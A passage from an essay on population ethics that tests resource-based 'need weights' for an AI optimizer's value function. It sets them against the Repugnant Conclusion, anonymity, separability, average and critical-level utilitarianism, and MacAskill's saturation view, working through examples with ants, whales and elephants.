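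Digital minds make the distinction harder still, because a company can build expensive needs into a mind to win it a larger share. The mind resembles the blind child in that it can't help what it needs, but the company chose those needs. The company's plan succeeds if the designer raises the mind's weight; otherwise the mind suffers for a decision it didn't make. One solution would be to make the company set aside enough money to support the mind before creating it, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for parents in a world where having children is too easy. The mind would then have what it needs without taking anything from the others.

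## Testing the weights against population ethics

Economists usually take the population as given. Population ethics also compares worlds that contain different beings. The need-weighted sum of welfare can rank these worlds too, including ones that no optimizer could bring about.

### Barely happy humans and barely happy whales

Weighting moral claims by resource use does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Every human has the same weight, so the weights make no difference when we compare one human population with another. Slightly more than a hundred trillion people with welfare 0.01 each therefore rank above a utopia of ten billion people with welfare 100 each, just as they do under total utilitarianism.

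Fewer animals are needed to outweigh the utopia if they are larger. If moral weight is proportional to body mass, a 100-tonne whale counts as about 1,400 people, and just over 70 billion barely happy whales are better than the utopia. With ants, it takes about a sextillion (10^21). Sebo's argument for vast populations of ants still works, but it requires ten million times as many ants as it would without the weighting.

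The economist Schmidt (2020), in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks philosophers have overlooked the resources that the populations in Parfit's argument would need. The argument gets from a small happy world, A, to a huge drab one, Z, by adding people one at a time and sharing welfare equally after each addition. Once the population passes the size that maximizes total welfare on a fixed budget, every further step needs more resources than the last, so Z has far more resources than A. In Schmidt's view, Z repels us because it spreads those resources over too many people. A world with Z's resources and A's population would be much better than either. If that world isn't available, Z is still better than A, much as a free meal at a restaurant you dislike can be better than eating at home.

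In the one-species model, the best use of 1,000 c0 was 368 beings with welfare 1. A drab world of 37,000 beings with welfare 0.01 has slightly higher total welfare, but it needs about 37,400 c0. With those resources, the original 368 beings could have welfare of about 4.6 each, for a total of 1,700. An optimizer could reach a still higher total with about 13,700 beings at welfare 1.

Z still ranks above A. Schmidt accepts that ranking and only tries to explain why it feels wrong. He also assumes that both worlds are equally efficient at turning resources into welfare. Under equal weights, the ants and O'Brien's mice violate this assumption, because a world full of them can rank above a human utopia that uses the same resources.

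Need weights help here. If they give every kind of being the same weighted welfare per unit of resource, then a crowd of barely happy ants or whales wastes resources that could give fewer beings much better lives. If the weights were exact, the optimizer would never choose the crowd.

### One elephant or seventy people

The philosopher Will MacAskill notes in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper for the research organization Forethought, that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept the principle of anonymity. Under this principle, two worlds with the same number of beings at each level of welfare are equally good, whoever is at which level. Need weights violate anonymity. If a human is in agony and an ant is comfortable, the weights imply that swapping their levels of welfare makes the world much better.

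One human's agony outweighs that of 9,999,999 ants, even if each ant suffers as intensely as the human. Because u is the same for the human and each ant, this result doesn't depend on ants suffering less, though many people will accept it because they doubt that an ant can suffer as much as a human.

If claims are weighted by body mass, a five-tonne elephant counts as much as about 70 people, so the optimizer would spare the elephant a pain rather than spare 70 people the same pain. Weighting by resting metabolic rate, which scales with body mass to the power 0.75, lowers the figure to about 25 people. Weighting by total footprint lowers it to 1.4, but only because that measure includes the fuel people burn, which seems irrelevant to how much an elephant's pain matters.

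O'Brien's version of total utilitarianism rules out these weights by requiring a unit of welfare to have the same value in every species. But Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which a being's moral status multiplies its claims, and they cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan on how status affects the weight of an interest. If status came from psychological capacities, such a view could put humans above ants, but it would give no reason to put an elephant above 70 humans because of its size.

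### Whether small animals can outweigh a human life

Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, asks whether any number of benefits to small animals could matter more than saving one human life. He focuses on species whose members have at most a thousandth of a human's capacity for lifetime welfare.

One argument for always saving the human is that tiny benefits are irrelevant when something much larger is at stake. Most people would save a life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Lohmar tests this principle on an imaginary species whose lives contain so much welfare that a whole human life is tiny by comparison. Under the same principle, we should save one of these beings rather than any number of humans. Suppose the being would gain a million times as much as any human could, and the same resources could instead help a billion humans as much as possible.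 Lohmar thinks favoring the one being would be clearly wrong.

He adds an argument from fairness. People can almost always use extra money to save human lives, so absolute priority for humans would mean never helping small animals, however cheaply we could do it. Even a minute spent letting a bee out of a room would be a mistake, because enough saved minutes could help a human. He also asks us to take the point of view of the bee, whose life may be short and simple but is the only one it has.

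Lohmar still wants to say that headaches can't outweigh a life. He tentatively suggests that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to the recipient's capacity for welfare. Saving a bee's life is then relevant when a human life is at stake, but curing a headache isn't. Relative size alone would not work, because if curing a headache and saving a bee produced equal welfare, we would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache.

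Need weights are compatible with Lohmar's main conclusion. Under these weights, if an ant's life contains a thousandth as much welfare as a human's, more than ten billion ants' lives outweigh one human life. But the weighting counts against ants twice, because they have less welfare and need fewer resources. Lohmar suggests that fairness, if anything, calls for special consideration for species with little capacity for welfare. Because need weighting adds everything up, enough headaches would also outweigh a human life. Lohmar rejects that result, but Alastair Norcross, the philosopher who introduced the example, accepts it.

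### Beings nobody can affect

Suppose we have to choose between two populations, and some other beings exist whichever we choose. A theory is separable if these other beings never change which option is better. MacAskill gives the ancient Egyptians and distant aliens as examples of beings that seem irrelevant to our choices about the future.

Need weights pass this test if they are fixed, because the unaffected beings then add the same amount to both totals and cancel out. If a designer recalculates the weights from resource scarcity, a distant herd that uses a lot of phosphorus can change how much everyone else counts.

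Share weights fail the test because they make each species contribute its average welfare, so whether a new person makes the world better depends on people whose lives stay the same. Adding a person with welfare 5 to nine people with welfare 3 raises the average to 3.2, but adding that person to nine people with welfare 7 lowers it to 6.8.

The compromise that gives each member a weight of P^(−k), where P is the species' population, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a large population, a new member adds to the score only if its welfare is more than k times the species' average. With k at 0.2, adding a person with welfare 1 raises the score if everyone else averages 3 but lowers it if they average 7.

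### Weights as a design device

A defender can reply, as with digital minds, that the weights are meant to control an optimizer, not to measure value, so none of these tests apply. In *After Alignment*, a dialogue between Dearnaley and Seth Herd, Herd describes Dearnaley's ethical system as a proposal about what humans would want, rather than a claim about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

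The reply answers someone who thinks the weights are meant to measure how much an ant's agony matters. But the optimizer would still treat that agony as if it hardly mattered, even when human survival wasn't at stake, and nobody had argued that this was right.

The defender also needs a separate reason for wanting the outcome. In the comments on *Moral value for sentient animals*, Dearnaley points out that it is easy to design an ethical system that makes any given outcome the best one, for example by scoring each world on how closely it resembles that outcome. He thinks the challenge is to find a system that also ranks other worlds sensibly and stays stable when conditions change. By that standard, it matters that need weights put one elephant ahead of 70 people.

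If the weights are only a means, the designer should also be willing to replace them with a better one. A rule requiring the optimizer to keep eight billion humans living well would protect people without discounting an ant's pain. When a new kind of being turns up, the designer can only ask how many of them there should be, not what weight each one deserves, since the weights were never meant to measure what anyone deserves.

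### Average welfare, critical levels and slower growth

Population ethicists have proposed several alternatives to adding up everyone's welfare. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed critical level from the welfare of each life before adding, so a life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. In sublinear theories, value grows more slowly than population, for example when average welfare is multiplied by the square root or the logarithm of population size.

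The table applies these theories to the choice between eight billion people and the 80 quadrillion ants that could live on the same resources. A human life has welfare 1, and an ant's life has welfare of either 0.001 or 1. The table compares one generation of each to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Theory | Humans | Ants with welfare 0.001 | Ants with welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, equal weights | 8 billion | 80 trillion | 80 quadrillion |
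| Total, need weights | 8 billion | 8 million | 8 billion |
| Average | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Critical level of 0.01 | 7.9 billion | −720 trillion | 79 quadrillion |
| Critical level of 0.0005 | 8 billion | 40 trillion | 80 quadrillion |
| Average × square root of population | 89,000 | 283,000 | 283 million |
| Average × logarithm of population | 22.8 | 0.04 | 38.9 |

Average utilitarianism favors humans over ants as long as humans are happier, but it would favor ants if they were slightly happier than humans. If humans are happier, it would also favor letting the 20 quadrillion ants alive today die out, because they lower the average, and then letting everyone except the happiest human die out too.

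Average utilitarianism's best-known flaw is the Sadistic Conclusion. As Schmidt explains, adding a few lives of suffering can lower the average less than adding many mildly good lives. Suppose the world contains only eight billion people, each with welfare 1. Adding a billion people in torment, each at −1, lowers the average to 0.78. Adding eight billion contented ants, which use about as many resources as 800 people, lowers it to 0.5, so average utilitarianism implies that it is better to add the tormented people.

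*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that, under certain circumstances, many theories that don't simply add up value come to agree with theories that do. Average utilitarianism shows how this can happen. If N beings already exist with average welfare A, a new one with welfare u changes the average by

(u − A)/(N + 1).

When N is very large, a small addition barely changes N + 1. The optimizer therefore ranks small additions by the total of u − A, as if A were a critical level. If each of today's ants had a welfare of 0.001, that level would be about 0.001, so adding another ant would make almost no difference and adding another human would be a large gain.

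An explicit critical level doesn't change with the number of ants, but whether it protects humans depends on where it is set. If an ant's welfare is 0.001, a level of 0.01 excludes ants, but a level of 0.0005 includes them, and they then outweigh humans by 5,000 to one. If an ant's life were as good as a human's, any level that excluded ants would also exclude humans.

Mice pose a similar problem. On O'Brien's figures, a mouse's lifetime welfare is about 0.00625, and the food one person eats in a lifetime could feed 24,000 mice, one generation after another. At a critical level of 0.00625, the mice add nothing. At 0.005, each mouse adds only 0.00125, but together they add 30, compared with slightly less than 1 for the human. The critical level protects humans only if it is at least close to a mouse's lifetime welfare. Even then, an optimizer could look for a small animal that lives longer.

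A high critical level also makes ordinary good lives count as bad. With a critical level of 0.01, every contented ant lowers the score by 0.009. The optimizer would let the ants die out, and it would choose to create a thousand people in torment over a million contented ants. The Repugnant Conclusion also returns, with a huge population just above the critical level.

Patrick Williamson's *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism* (2021) asks whether every species should have the same critical level, and argues that either answer leads to trouble. In the ant case, a single level high enough to protect humans would count almost every small animal's life as a loss. But if ants have their own lower level, contented ants can exceed it, and the optimizer will favor them again. *Multi-species Population Ethics with Critical Levels* raises the related question of whether a human's existence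 is better than an animal's when both have the same welfare. That would require a lower critical level for humans than for animals. To exclude ants this way, the designer would have to set their level higher than an ant's welfare can reach, which is close to banning ants.

Dearnaley considers a sublinear view in the comments on his post. He has a persistent feeling that if the population fell by about 20 percent, everyone might be 10 to 15 percent happier, and that this would be an improvement. A total utilitarian would disagree, because total welfare would fall by 8 to 12 percent. Dearnaley wonders about making utility "mildly nonlinear in population", but the change would have to be quite large. If value is average welfare times P^a, where P is population, the smaller population is better only when a is below 0.43 for a 10 percent gain in happiness, or below 0.63 for a 15 percent gain.

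Even the square root favors ants over humans. Having ten million times as many beings still multiplies the score by about 3,200, which more than makes up for each ant having a thousandth of a human's welfare. The logarithm favors humans as long as an ant has less than about 59 percent of a human's welfare.

Dearnaley also worries that such a theory might give the wrong answers about gambles with many lives. Under the square-root version, a coin flip between losing nobody and losing all eight billion people is exactly as good as losing six billion for certain. More generally, Schmidt sees no reason why each additional person should matter less. Resources do less and less good as one person gets more of them, but a new person starts with almost nothing.

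### The saturation view

MacAskill keeps the idea of diminishing value but applies it to similar experiences instead of numbers of beings. He points out that, with fixed resources, any theory based only on levels of welfare implies that we should fill the world with copies of the most efficient life. He calls this the monoculture problem, and a planet full of ants would be one example.

The saturation view can be pictured as a dark color wheel whose points are all the possible types of experience. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A point's brightness rises more slowly as more light reaches it, and never passes a fixed maximum. The value of a world is the wheel's total brightness minus a similar total for bad experiences. In MacAskill's toy version, the wheel has nine cells, and a cell that receives welfare x has brightness x/(x +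 1). A world with only one type of being always has a value below 6, while a varied world can get close to 9.

The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the wheel. MacAskill gives some support for this by suggesting that a bike ride can be barely pleasant but a moment of creative insight can't. The maximum also limits gambling. Suppose someone repeatedly offers to multiply total welfare by ten, with a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything each time. A total utilitarian who maximizes expected value would accept 50,000 times in a row, leaving about a one in five sextillion chance of ending up with anything. Need weights have no maximum, so an optimizer using them would accept too.

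To apply the view to the ant case, suppose humans and ants each light a separate region with a maximum brightness of 1. If humans get all the resources, x in their region is 1. Ants produce 10,000 times as much welfare from the same resources, so if they get everything, x in their region is 10,000. Humans alone then score 0.5, and ants alone score 0.9999. The best division gives humans 98 percent of the resources and ants 2 percent, for a score of 1.49. If the designer has misjudged the ants' welfare by a factor of ten, the human share only moves to 94 or 99 percent, whereas under need weights an error that size would wipe out one of the two.

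But this works only because the ants' region nears its maximum brightness so quickly. If it took a million times as much welfare to reach the same brightness, both regions would stay almost dark, brightness would rise nearly in proportion to welfare, and the optimizer would give everything to the ants. In this model, humans get any resources only if a world of ants alone would reach more than 99 percent of its region's maximum brightness.

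MacAskill prefers a version of the view in which saturation comes late, so that it matches total utilitarianism in ordinary cases. In one of his examples, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the maximum. Eighty quadrillion ants is far fewer than that, so this version would permit replacing humanity with them.

The result also depends on how similar ants are to each other. A commenter on Dearnaley's post suggested treating all ants as copies, with the combined moral weight of one ant. Dearnaley replied that there are more than 12,000 species of ants, and that two random ants are much less alike genetically than two random humans. But a human brain has about a million times as many synapses as an ant brain, which gives it far more room for individuality. A designer who measured similarity by genes could give insects most of the moral weight.

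MacAskill admits that he chose much of this structure because it gives attractive results. This is similar to Dearnaley's fudge factor, although MacAskill also argues that variety is valuable in itself. Most people offered an extremely long life would rather have many wonderful experiences than repeat the single best one forever, even if they could never get bored. MacAskill acknowledges in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that the idea is old. Philosophers since Plato have used it to explain why God would create so many kinds of creature. He says his contribution is turning it into a formal theory and showing that the same structure helps with other problems.

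Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from this kind of variety. MacAskill answered that the value lies in the pattern of the world, not in any individual's experience. *The Reified Referent*, a forum post that develops Thornley's objection, replies that a pattern that perhaps no one will ever experience can't matter morally in itself, and that valuing it amounts to inventing someone who benefits from it.

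Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised other problems. One argued that if enough people had already had lives of bliss, giving one person the first M&M anyone had ever eaten could matter more than giving such lives to endless others. Another asked why brightness needs a maximum at all. A logarithm also rises more and more slowly, but it has no limit and would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader with an identical twin asked whether the twins' similar lives gave them less moral worth.

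The twin's question points to a failure of separability, because the value of one life depends on whether anyone else has lived a similar one. MacAskill replies that the failure is limited. Aliens affect the value of our choices only if their experiences are close enough to ours to light the same part of the wheel, and he thinks each experience should light only a tiny part.

MacAskill considers suffering the most serious problem. If bad experiences also saturate, adding more of a common kind of suffering hardly makes the world worse. In a region with a maximum of 1, if the amount of suffering x is already 99, doubling it lowers the world's value by only 0.005. An optimizer could then double the suffering of an enormous population to create a few pleasures of a new kind. He could avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh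 an almost certain utopia.
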